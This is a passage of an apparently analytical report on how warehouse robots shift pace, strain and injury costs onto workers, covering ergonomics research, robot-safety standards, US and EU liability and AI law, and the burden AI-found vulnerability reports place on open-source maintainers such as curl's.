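Slowing down is the exception, because it reduces the repetitions directly. It could protect a picker as well as a lower quota would, but only the firm can ensure that pickers aren't penalized for falling behind. Adding staff also reduces each picker's repetitions. Ten pickers have to average 300 items an hour each to move 3,000, while twelve have to average only 250.

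The hierarchy ranks measures by how effective they generally are, so a lower-level measure can sometimes achieve more. In Amazon's job-rotation trial, for example, strain injuries fell by half, although a trial at one warehouse is too little evidence that rotation works better than redesigning the station. Still, a firm has good reason to rotate its pickers while it waits for a better robot. NIOSH likewise considers administrative controls useful while an employer puts stronger ones in place.

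### Experiments on who sets the pace

Researchers in the Netherlands have run experiments on collaborative picking, in which a worker walks the aisles with a mobile robot and loads items onto it. They compared an arrangement in which the robot follows the picker with one in which the picker follows the robot and has less autonomy.

*Leader-follower relationships in technologically advanced operations* (2023), Alexandros Pasparakis's doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, compares productivity and accuracy under the two arrangements and then examines how workers experience them. A journal article on the subject, *In control or under control?*, appeared in February 2026.

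Pickers were 8.3 percent more productive when they led the robot, according to MH&L News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024). The figure comes from an article by Debjit Roy and René de Koster, who supervised the dissertation, and the article appears to describe the same experiment. They concluded that giving people a suitable interface and a little choice in their tasks can make the whole system more productive.

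The results for workers' experience were different. Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster (2023) reported in *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers* that working with a robot raised job satisfaction in both arrangements, but more so when people followed the robot. Some people may be relieved not to have to decide where to go next. A firm that wants output would therefore let the picker lead, while one that struggles to keep staff might let the robot lead.

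These findings complicate the idea that control over the pace protects workers. The people who led could have slowed down but didn't, and higher output means more repetitions. An 8.3 percent increase in output would add about 200 items to an average Amazon picker's shift. At Elderwand's estimate of 0.7 to 0.9 percent more injury risk per 100 items, the risk would rise by 1.4 to 1.8 percent. That is a small increase, and leading may have benefits that offset it, such as being able to pause when something hurts.

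Neither arrangement closely resembles a goods-to-person station, where the picker stands still. The nearest equivalent to leading would be a button that calls the next pod. An experiment could compare this button with automatic delivery, but the result would depend on whether the firm still timed how long pickers took to press it.

People also differ in whether they want to lead. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) describes a framework in which the robot continually monitors a person's preference and performance, and gradually adjusts how they divide and schedule tasks. The system would then adapt to the worker, when usually the worker has to adapt to the system. But somebody has to define good performance, and if the firm defines it as items per hour, the robot could end up leading the people who most need to slow down.

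Working faster has had mixed effects in laboratory studies without warehouse robots. Bosch and colleagues found in 2011 that people doing assembly tasks at a higher pace produced more but made more mistakes. In a 2020 study of handover tasks in supermarkets, Roy and Edan found that people working at a high pace weren't necessarily more productive than those at a normal pace. A firm that speeds up its pickers may therefore gain less than it expects, and someone has to correct the extra mistakes.

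Research in real warehouses has concentrated on output. *Together, we travel* (Klumpp, 2023) found that collaborative robots could cut picking time by up to 33.57 percent, depending on product weight, travel distance and how close together the picks were. At the maximum saving, a worker could do about 50 percent more picks in the same shift. INFORMS's *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together* (2026) reports that more flexible collaboration between people and robots can also raise productivity. A firm could use either gain to shorten the work instead of increasing its volume, but productivity measures don't show which it chose.

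In their article, De Koster and Roy also credit collaboration with reducing fatigue, according to warehouseautomation.ca's *AutoStore, Ocado, OPEX, Exotec, Locus, Amazon*. This is plausible for a picker who no longer pushes a cart, but a less tired picker could still be wearing out a shoulder.

### From a laboratory session to years of shifts

Laboratory studies can compare the same person working at two speeds, which avoids the weakness in the Core AI team's comparison of fast and slow workers at Amazon. These experiments give good evidence about immediate effects, such as how fast people choose to work and how many errors they make.

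A laboratory experiment can't show how many people will get injured. Amazon's 2024 rate was 6.0 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 6 in about 200,000 hours. At that rate, 100 people who each spent two hours in a laboratory would be expected to have 0.006 injuries in total, so researchers would have to run the experiment about 170 times to expect one injury.

Laboratory experiments can measure early signs of strain, such as discomfort or muscle fatigue, but these are uncertain guides to later injury. A participant picking 300 items an hour would handle 600 in two hours, while the Amazon worker who developed bulging discs after two months had handled nearly 100,000. Participants also go home afterward, whereas a picker returns the next day with whatever soreness remains. And participants won't lose a job for working slowly, so they may take pauses that an employee wouldn't risk.

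A trial in a working warehouse could address these problems, but it would have to be large. It would need roughly 1,300 full-time workers at each pace for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 injuries per 100 workers to 9. Detecting a rise from 6 to 7 would take about 10,000 at each pace. Because workers in the same building share managers and equipment, the trial would need even more workers than these figures suggest. Few companies could run such a trial, but Amazon could by reviving the pod-gap test it halted.

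### Preventing the hazard before anyone buys the equipment

Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. NIOSH calls preventing hazards at that stage Prevention through Design. A developer can lower the top bin of a pod on a drawing at little cost, but lowering it later means replacing or rebuilding every pod in every warehouse. A firm can also avoid a hazard when it chooses new equipment, by rejecting a system that needs an unsafe pace to pay for itself.

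Amazon says it follows this approach. Before it buys equipment or builds a facility, its design engineers work with ergonomists, industrial hygienists and safety engineers, using simulations to plan workflow and where equipment goes. It also upgrades equipment and changes layouts at existing sites. One result is a height-adjustable table that brings items to a comfortable level. Since 2019, Amazon has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety, including new technology, ergonomic improvements and training.

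These are the right kinds of measure, and Amazon's injury rates have fallen over the same period. But the changes it describes mostly concern height, weight and visibility. It presents robotic arms as the way to reduce repetitive motion, and the arms do help with the tasks they take over. None of the design changes it describes limits how quickly a person has to pick.

Amazon carried out 10.4 million safety inspections in 2025, partly to check that its controls were working. That averages up to 14 a day at each of its more than 2,000 sites, so most were probably brief. Quick checks work well for finding a blocked walkway or a broken guard, but they are much less likely to reveal strain that builds up over months in someone whose station meets every requirement.

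The company also relies on workers to identify what its designers missed. In 2025, more than 200,000 employees, at most a fifth of an operations workforce of over a million, used its feedback tool, Dragonfly, to suggest safety improvements. Some suggestions led to changes in equipment, such as sensors and flashing lights that warn people when a forklift is near. Workers who speak up can get a much stronger control than they could apply alone, if someone with authority over the equipment acts on the suggestion.

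Amazon also encourages employees to slow down or stop if something doesn't feel right. But if the system records the lost minutes as time off task, a picker who stops because of a sore wrist may still receive a warning.

### What the robot-safety standards cover

Technical standards could make the prevention of hazards at the design stage more consistent between companies. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It has two parts, one mainly for the robot's manufacturer and the other for the integrator, the company that turns the robot into a working installation.

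According to the American National Standards Institute, the manufacturer's part of the standard covers safe design, protective measures and the information that must accompany the robot. It treats the robot as an unfinished machine because the danger depends on what the integrator adds. An arm moving tissue boxes is much less dangerous than the same arm moving hot metal bolts.

The integrator's part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the items it handles, the program and the surrounding equipment. The integrator has to assess the risks, arrange the layout, install safeguards and check that they work. The revision also includes requirements for people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate document. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because the safety of sharing a space depends on the whole installation.

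According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the user receives an instruction handbook explaining the installation, its intended use and its limits. ISO defines the user as the entity responsible for using the installation, which in a warehouse means the firm that deploys it. The introduction to the ISO standard lists employers and employees as separate groups that it may affect and that had the opportunity to help draft it. But the standard's two parts don't set out the employer's duties as they do the manufacturer's and integrator's. The US version adds a third part, approved in October 2025, which The Robot Report describes as addressing user requirements that the ISO standards leave out.

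The standard is much more detailed about collisions than about pace. The part for integrators has annexes on how far a robot must stay from a person and on limits for contact between them, but no clause on pace or repetition. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, includes a table matching its clauses to European machinery requirements. The clauses it matches to ergonomics concern layout, manual loading stations, protective devices and robots that a person guides by hand.

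The standard covers pace indirectly, because integrators must also use ISO's general method for assessing machine risks, which includes ergonomic hazards. ISO's guidance on applying that method (ISO, 2016) advises designers to avoid tying an operator's rhythm to a machine's automatic cycles. It also recognizes that a back strained by an awkward posture can be as serious as a cut from a sharp edge. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation includes "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" among its ergonomic principles. A designer who follows this guidance would have to consider the pod queue, but would have no limit on picks per hour comparable to the limits on contact.

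ISO 10218 leaves out much of a goods-to-person system. ISO defines an industrial robot as a manipulator that can move in at least three axes, and it excludes the movement of mobile platforms. Arms such as Vulcan and Robin fit that definition, but the robots that carry pods don't, because they have no arm.

R15.08, the US standard for mobile robots, separates the duties of manufacturer, integrator and user more clearly. ANSI describes one part for the manufacturer, another for robots adapted to a particular site or working as a fleet, and a third, published in 2026, for the user. The manufacturer must document the environment in which the robot can operate with acceptable risk and pass the key information on to the integrator and the user.

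A manufacturer could use that document to specify a maximum pick rate for the people at the stations, and a cautious buyer could ask for such a limit before signing a contract. Amazon is the manufacturer, integrator and user of many of its robots, so the request would have to come from inside the company.

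## What the law now requires of developers, employers and workers

Candace Dixon developed bulging discs after two months of stowing goods at a robotic station in an Amazon warehouse, and she received a workers' compensation settlement. When she spoke to the news outlet Reveal, the money was running out and she was struggling to find another job, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*.

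In her account, nothing had malfunctioned. Much of safety and liability law developed around accidents, such as a hand caught in a press, so it is hard to apply to an injury like hers. What the law offers depends on the country and the state, and on whether the employer bought the robots or built them.

### The employer's general duty

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires US employers to keep work free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA relies on this clause for strain injuries because it has no specific rule about them. OSHA issued one in November 2000, but Congress repealed it four months later.

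To win a contested case, OSHA has to prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it. An inspector can establish most of this for an unguarded blade by looking at it, but when the hazard is a fast pace, experts have to argue about how many picks cause how much strain, and the obvious remedy, slowing the work, reduces the firm's output. Washington State ran into this difficulty in its failed case against Amazon under the state's own safety law. Internal research like Project Soteria's can help prove that a firm recognized a hazard, which gives firms a reason not to do such research.

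The clause would have given Dixon no money. Penalties go to the government, and employees can't sue under the act. The penalties are also small for a large company. OSHA first proposed a $15,625 penalty for Amazon's Waukegan dock, the most it could then charge for a single serious violation.

The act also requires employees to follow safety rules, although OSHA can't fine them for failing to. They can report a hazard, and the employer may not retaliate. But federal rules protect employees who refuse a task only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to go through the usual channels. The rules don't protect an employee who refuses a task because it makes their back slightly worse each week.

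### Compensation without fault

Workers' compensation pays an injured employee whether or not the employer was careless. In return, the employee usually gives up the right to sue the employer. Plaintiff Magazine's *Food processing* explains that compensation is generally an employee's exclusive remedy in California, with exceptions such as when an employer failed to buy insurance. Deschenaux (2022), in *Workers' Comp 'Exclusive Remedy' Rule Barred Barista's Lawsuit*, reports that this rule blocked a negligence suit by a barista who was hurt at the grocery store where she worked. Gail Gottherer, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2015), expected workers' compensation to treat an injury caused by a robot much like one caused by a co-worker.

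Compensation covers medical care and typically about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a cap, but it doesn't cover pain. Someone who normally earns $800 a week would receive about $533 and lose roughly $6,900 over 26 weeks, though the benefits are untaxed, which offsets part of the loss. A worker with a permanent injury also receives an award based on the degree of disability. An employee who moves to restricted duty at full pay has no lost wages to claim, even if the work is painful.

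Workers' compensation gives employers a reason to prevent injuries, because insurers raise premiums after claims and the largest firms often pay claims themselves. In the earlier cost formula, this shifts some of the workers' loss back to the firm even if wages never adjust for the strain. But the shift happens only after a doctor has diagnosed an injury and someone has accepted that work caused it. California covers injuries that build up through repeated strain, while Virginia excludes most of them. No state's system pays workers for the effort of avoiding an injury.

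### Suing an outside manufacturer

Compensation law protects the employer, but an injured worker can still sue another company that helped cause the harm. FindLaw describes the case of Wanda Holbrook, who was inspecting machinery in Michigan when a robot struck her in the head and killed her. Michigan law generally shields an employer from liability for an employee's death unless the employer acted intentionally. The lawsuit therefore focused on the robot's design and safety systems, alleging that the machine should never have been able to reach the area where she was working.

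If Dixon's employer had bought its robots from an outside supplier, she could have tried a similar claim. She would have had to show that the station was defective, which in most states means that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Her lawyers might have proposed a 10-second gap between pods or a lower top bin. The supplier would probably have answered that the station worked as intended and that the employer set the targets. A maximum pick rate in the manual would have strengthened that defense.

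A worker who wins a suit against a developer can recover damages for pain and all lost wages. The employer or its insurer can usually recover what it paid in compensation from the award, and Gottherer noted that an employer can bring its own claim over a badly designed robot. These suits are the main way American law transfers the cost of a worker's injury to a developer, and they work much better when a robot arm hits someone than when it creates extra work for them.

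When a worker is hired through a staffing agency, an injury case involves an additional company. Courthouse News reports that after a temporary worker named Smith died at an Amazon facility, his family sued Amazon, the facility's operator Genco, and the equipment maker Dematic, but not the staffing agency that had hired him. The family's lawyers treated the pace of work as part of the cause of the fatal accident, accusing Amazon and Genco in the complaint of demanding "herculean production." Companies in Amazon's position often argue that they should also count as employers because they controlled the work, which would give them the same protection from lawsuits as the agency.

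### When the employer built the robot

Amazon employs the picker and also designs the robot. It would normally be open to a product-liability suit as the manufacturer, but employers are normally immune from suits by their employees. Lawyers use the term "dual capacity" doctrine for the argument that an employee should be able to sue an employer that is also the manufacturer, despite this immunity.

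In 1952 California's supreme court let a nurse named Duprey sue the chiropractor who employed her over his treatment of her work injury, because he had treated her as a doctor would treat any patient. In *Shook v. Jacuzzi*, a 1976 case, injured workers argued that their employer was separately liable as the designer and manufacturer of the device that hurt them. The court found Duprey's case "readily distinguishable." The state supreme court accepted that argument against a manufacturer in *Bell v. Industrial Vangas* in 1981, but the legislature overruled most of the decision the following year.

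California law now bars employees from suing their employer as the maker of a defective product unless the employer sold or leased the product to an independent company, which then provided it for the employee's use. This narrow exception can't cover a robot that its maker uses only in its own warehouses. If Amazon sold the same robot to another warehouse operator, that operator's workers could sue Amazon over the design, but Amazon's own workers still couldn't.

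Courts in other states have mostly rejected such claims too. Robinson's *United States Employer Not Liable Under Dual Capacity Theory* describes *Scott v. Hydra-Walk* (2019), in which a federal court in North Dakota barred an injured employee's product claim against an employer that had merged with the manufacturer of the allegedly defective product and taken on all its liabilities. The court would have required the company to have a second role, with obligations independent of those it had as an employer. Montana has also rejected the dual capacity doctrine, according to Robinson's *Montana Warehouse Manager's Dual Capacity Action Against Boss/Owner of Building Fails*. But in *Billy v. Consolidated Machine Tool* (1980), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an employer that had inherited the manufacturer's liability through a merger.

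Amazon renamed Kiva as Amazon Robotics, which was a separate subsidiary for years. In January 2021 that subsidiary merged into Amazon.com Services LLC and became one of its divisions, according to the complaint of Gilimex (2022), a Vietnamese supplier that sued Amazon over a collapse in orders for pods. Federal labor and safety cases have named Amazon.com Services as the employer at Amazon warehouses. Before the merger, an injured picker in many states could have argued that the robotics subsidiary was an outside manufacturer. That argument is much weaker for a robot built since the merger. If the robot was built earlier, the New York and North Dakota decisions support opposite conclusions. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Amazon merged the companies to avoid injury claims.

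Suppose, for illustration, that a robot injures a worker, causing $50,000 in medical bills, $40,000 in lost wages and pain valued at $60,000. Workers' compensation pays the medical bills and two-thirds of the wages, or about $76,700. A successful claim against an outside manufacturer could cover the remaining $73,300, before legal fees. If the employer built the robot and has immunity, the worker bears that $73,300. Many claims against manufacturers fail, so the average difference in what workers recover is smaller.

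A company that controls the design, the layout and the targets can choose any available remedy without negotiating with anyone, yet it can face less liability for a bad design than two separate companies would. This is odd under the theory that liability should fall on the cheapest cost avoider.

### State laws on warehouse quotas

California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, addresses pace more directly. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 at warehouses across the state. The employer must give each employee a written description of every quota that applies to them, including what happens to people who miss it. No quota may prevent employees from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety laws. An employee who believes a quota does this can ask for 90 days of their own work-speed data. If the employer punishes someone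 within 90 days of such a request or a complaint, the law presumes retaliation.

Dixon's target of one item every 11 seconds is about 327 items an hour. AB 701 would have entitled her to see that number in writing and to take her breaks without penalty, but it sets no maximum quota. Employers disclose the quota when they hire someone, so applicants can't use it to choose the slower of two warehouses, which limits the disclosure's effect on wages.

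In June 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 per violation, for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and judges people against their colleagues. The commissioner considered this kind of peer comparison exactly what the law was meant to prevent. A target that moves with everyone's performance is harder to write down than a fixed number, and harder for an employee to plan a break around.

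The citations concern missing disclosures, so they don't show whether the law has reduced injuries. Comparing California injury rates before and after the law wouldn't show this either, because Amazon's recordable injury rate also fell nationally over the same period. A convincing study would compare similar warehouses in states with and without such laws.

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed their own quota laws. Minnesota's requires an investigation when a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30 percent above its industry's average, so its requirements depend partly on actual injuries. Since June 2025, New York has also required large warehouse employers to run a program for finding and reducing strain hazards. Such a program can lead to a slower pace if speed is found to be the problem, so it addresses Dixon's injury more directly than disclosure does.

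Unpaid time other than breaks is mostly governed by wage law rather than quota laws. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law didn't entitle workers at Amazon warehouses to pay for time spent waiting in security lines after their shifts, which the workers said took about 25 minutes a day. California requires employers to pay for time spent in comparable searches. Minimum-wage rules generally don't cover drivers whom the law treats as independent contractors.

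### European duties on employers and machine makers

Different rules would apply to an injury like Dixon's at an Amazon warehouse in Poland or Germany. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with a view to "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate." Employers must also consult workers about how new technology will affect their health and safety. Workers must take care and use machines correctly, but this duty doesn't reduce the employer's responsibility.

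The directive also prohibits employers from making workers bear any financial cost of safety measures. A policy that prevents injuries through unpaid leave, as the Soteria team's figures suggested Amazon's did, would be hard to reconcile with that principle. But the prohibition doesn't cover the attention or effort that workers put into staying safe.

Manufacturers have a parallel duty under the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Designers must reduce an operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible. The regulation also keeps the directive's principle of avoiding a work pace set by the machine, but neither law sets a numerical limit that an inspector could check.

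### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for high-risk AI systems between a "provider," which corresponds to the developer, and a "deployer," the firm that uses the system. These systems include software that monitors and evaluates employees, or that assigns them tasks based on their behavior or personal characteristics.

A provider must identify foreseeable risks to health and safety and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for any remaining risks and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order resembles the hierarchy of controls. The provider must also supply instructions and design the system so that a person can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it.

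The deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it performs and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do the job. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use.

The act comes closest to protecting discretion in its oversight rules. If a European warehouse used staffing software like AutoFlow and it counted as high-risk, someone would need real authority to reject its decisions. The managers at Kent had that authority only in principle. The act gives pickers information but not the authority to reject decisions.

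Much warehouse software may not count as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the category doesn't include every AI system used in employment. A program that ranks pickers by speed fits the definition, but one that sends the next pod to whichever station is free probably doesn't, because it allocates work without considering who is at the station. The second program may still have more influence on how fast pickers work.

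AI that serves as a safety component of a machine can also be high-risk. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system intended only to optimize performance has no "safety function," although it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A pod queue that moves quickly by design hasn't failed, so it could fall outside both high-risk categories.

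The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026. Duties for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses now begin on 2 December 2027. That list includes AI used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

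A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system into use before the relevant date can keep supplying units of the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Under this exemption, a staffing program that first went live in mid-2027 could spread to a hundred warehouses in 2028. Developers who update their software often would lose the exemption sooner if the regulator considers the updates significant.

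The Omnibus also moves machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, in rules that apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will, in principle, avoid a separate AI Act assessment, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Commission has to carry over the requirements for the system's design, along with the manufacturer's duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports. The list leaves out the deployer's duties, including the duty to inform workers. Employees would have to rely on general workplace law for information about an AI component in a robot. Software that evaluates individual workers would remain under the AI Act.

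A company that develops a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer under the act, so it has both sets of duties. Under US injury law, by contrast, an employer's decision to build its own system can leave an injured person with one fewer party to sue.

The AI Act's duty to train people is already in force for all AI systems, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. An airport whose shift manager couldn't complete the maintenance checklist might satisfy this duty with a short course.

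### Work through apps

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further on algorithmic management, but only for people who find work through a digital platform. It covers ride-hailing drivers, for example, but not employees of an ordinary warehouse. The EU expects it to benefit more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*.

Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* explains that if a platform appears to direct and control a person's work, EU law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell people how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and people can ask for an explanation and a review. These rules would restore some of the discretion and information that the UK drivers in Binns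 and colleagues' study had lost, but the UK is outside the EU.

For workers who count as employees, the platform must also assess the risks of accidents, strain and stress that its automated systems create, and it may not use those systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. Of the rules discussed here, this one most plainly addresses the harm of a fast pace before anyone is injured. The directive doesn't set a rate for waiting time, but employees are covered by national minimum-wage and working-time laws, which determine how much of the wait is paid.

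EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and progress was uneven. Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had started work on its legislation by March. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that in May Germany was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. CMS's undated *From gig to guarantee* found that Hungary had taken no steps. Where a country is late, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who loses out may have a claim against the state.

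### Defective products and software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, without proof of carelessness. Harm includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. When a case is technically complex, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect that the injured person would struggle to prove. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into use after that date.

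A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. Under such a rule, a janitor injured by a floor robot that strayed off course after a remote update could have a claim against the developer. The airport couldn't recover the cost of its torn mats under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes.

The directive defines "manufacturer" to include a company that makes a product for its own use, so an employer that builds its own robots can count as one. Whether an employee can sue that employer also depends on the country's accident insurance system. Germany's, for example, generally protects employers from injury claims unless they acted intentionally. The claim also requires a defect, so if a station worked exactly as designed and the employer had chosen a high target, the case would be as difficult in Germany as in Michigan.

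The rules differ most in how they treat the burdens that come before an injury:

| Rule | Who has the duty | Faster pace | Unpaid time | Lost discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US general duty clause | Employer | If OSHA proves a serious hazard | No | No |
| US workers' compensation | Employer | Only resulting injuries | Part of wages lost after an injury | No |
| US product liability | Usually an outside manufacturer | Only injuries from a defective design | Wages lost after an injury | No |
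| California's AB 701 | Employer | Disclosure, with no maximum | Protects breaks | No |
| EU framework directive | Employer | Yes, in general terms | No | Consultation on new technology |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Yes, in general terms | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk employment systems | Provider and deployer | Through the provider's risk assessment | No | For the person overseeing the system |
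| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform | No undue pressure on employees | Indirectly, through employee status | Explanation and human review |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Only injuries from a defective product | Wages lost after an injury | No |

### American proposals on AI liability

Congress is considering bills that would hold AI developers responsible for more of the harm their systems cause. The most ambitious is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and asked for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Maloy.

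*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

The bill concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, so it excludes most warehouse robots and staffing software unless they run on such a model. If one did, a picker might well count as a third party, since the developer's customer is the firm. If an AI agent managing a warehouse sent a cart through an area where someone was working, that could be an unintended action, and the developer could have to pay. But if the agent kept every station supplied at 350 items an hour because the firm had asked for that rate, it would be doing what both companies intended. A worker's sore shoulder would then be a side effect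 of an intended action, which the liability rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, doesn't clearly cover.

The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, drafted in 2025, has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability and "unconscionable" limits to liability.

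Such limits matter in a warehouse because a supplier's contract can make the buyer cover any claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, has written a model state bill that would void contracts passing a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. Under the bill, courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. A worker could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Because the bill builds on existing state law, workers' compensation immunity could still exempt the deployer from sharing that cost when the injured person is its own employee.

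## Dividing mitigation duties between AI developers and users

Liability rules mostly decide who pays after someone gets hurt, but many of the burdens in warehouses that use robots never lead to an injury. Who should prevent these burdens depends partly on whether the warehouse evidence applies to AI systems elsewhere.

### How far the warehouse evidence carries over

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Amazon, which both develops the robots and runs the warehouses. Its records show costs moving from a firm to its workers, but they are poor evidence of how a separate developer and user would divide them. Warehouses that get their robots from an outside supplier are better evidence of that.

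The airport that tried out Northfield's floor-scrubbing robots is one such site. Northfield updated the robots without telling the staff, the airport's administrators kept them on the day shift, and a contractor's janitors dealt with the results. One janitor complained of losing ten minutes a day. Suppose that sixteen janitors each lost that much every day for a year. At an invented wage of $20 an hour, their time would be worth about $19,500, and a bill of that size might have persuaded Northfield to send a message before each update. One trial can't show how suppliers usually behave, but in this one, involving three companies didn't lead anyone to count the janitors' time.

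Kawakami and colleagues argue that developers of AI tutoring systems have little incentive to learn how teachers work, because teachers are left out of decisions about which system to adopt. Some of these systems have added to teachers' workloads despite promises to reduce them.

The incentives found in warehouses might also exist in schools and offices, although the injury rates don't carry over because the work there doesn't involve lifting totes every few seconds. In the warehouse, people who didn't choose a system do extra work because of it, and those who could prevent that work with less effort don't bear the burden. The same can happen in an office when a manager has a chatbot draft a ten-page report in five minutes and a colleague needs an hour to correct it. If the colleague makes up the hour in the evening, the firm notices only the time the manager saved.

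### Software maintainers and AI-found flaws

Anyone can use open-source software for free, and its maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to fix its flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. The models find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them.

According to Anthropic (2026), the models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another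 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers.

The two counts agree almost exactly on how many reports maintainers received, but one implies that they had fixed 4 percent and the other 12 percent. The ledger may lag, since Anthropic reveals many details of a flaw only when its disclosure window closes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's figures, found the criticism only partly justified. It also noted that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Many of the reports were also recent, but even on Anthropic's count, about seven in eight had no known fix.

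Who checks the reports matters more here than the fixes. Anthropic's outside firms reproduce a flaw and write it up before a maintainer sees it, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63 percent) skipped that independent check and may include false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. If each unchecked report took two hours to check, a figure invented for illustration, maintainers would have taken on 6,450 hours of work, more than three years for one full-time person. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which describes a service that lets projects request free scans, explains that the company lacks the people to validate everything its models find.

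Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, 6 were minor ones and 9 were still undecided. Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because curl is a single, unusually well-tested project, and the firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. A report that counts as correct in Anthropic's figures can therefore take a maintainer hours to review and lead to no fix.

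Better AI has changed this burden without removing it. Junk reports led curl to stop paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. The reports then improved, and even more arrived. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day from all sources, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Most were long and detailed, and for each one he had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and write a public explanation. He was working more than he ever had, his wife was worried about his hours, and he thought he might soon have to cut them.

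Stenberg also welcomed the results. Every real report leads to a fix in software that has perhaps 30 billion installations. The flaws were curl's own, and an attacker could have found them too, so a maintainer isn't in quite the same position as a bystander harmed by someone else's activity. Parties other than the AI developer might also reasonably pay. Stenberg wants the companies that build curl into their products to fund more developers, since they get safer software whether or not they contribute.

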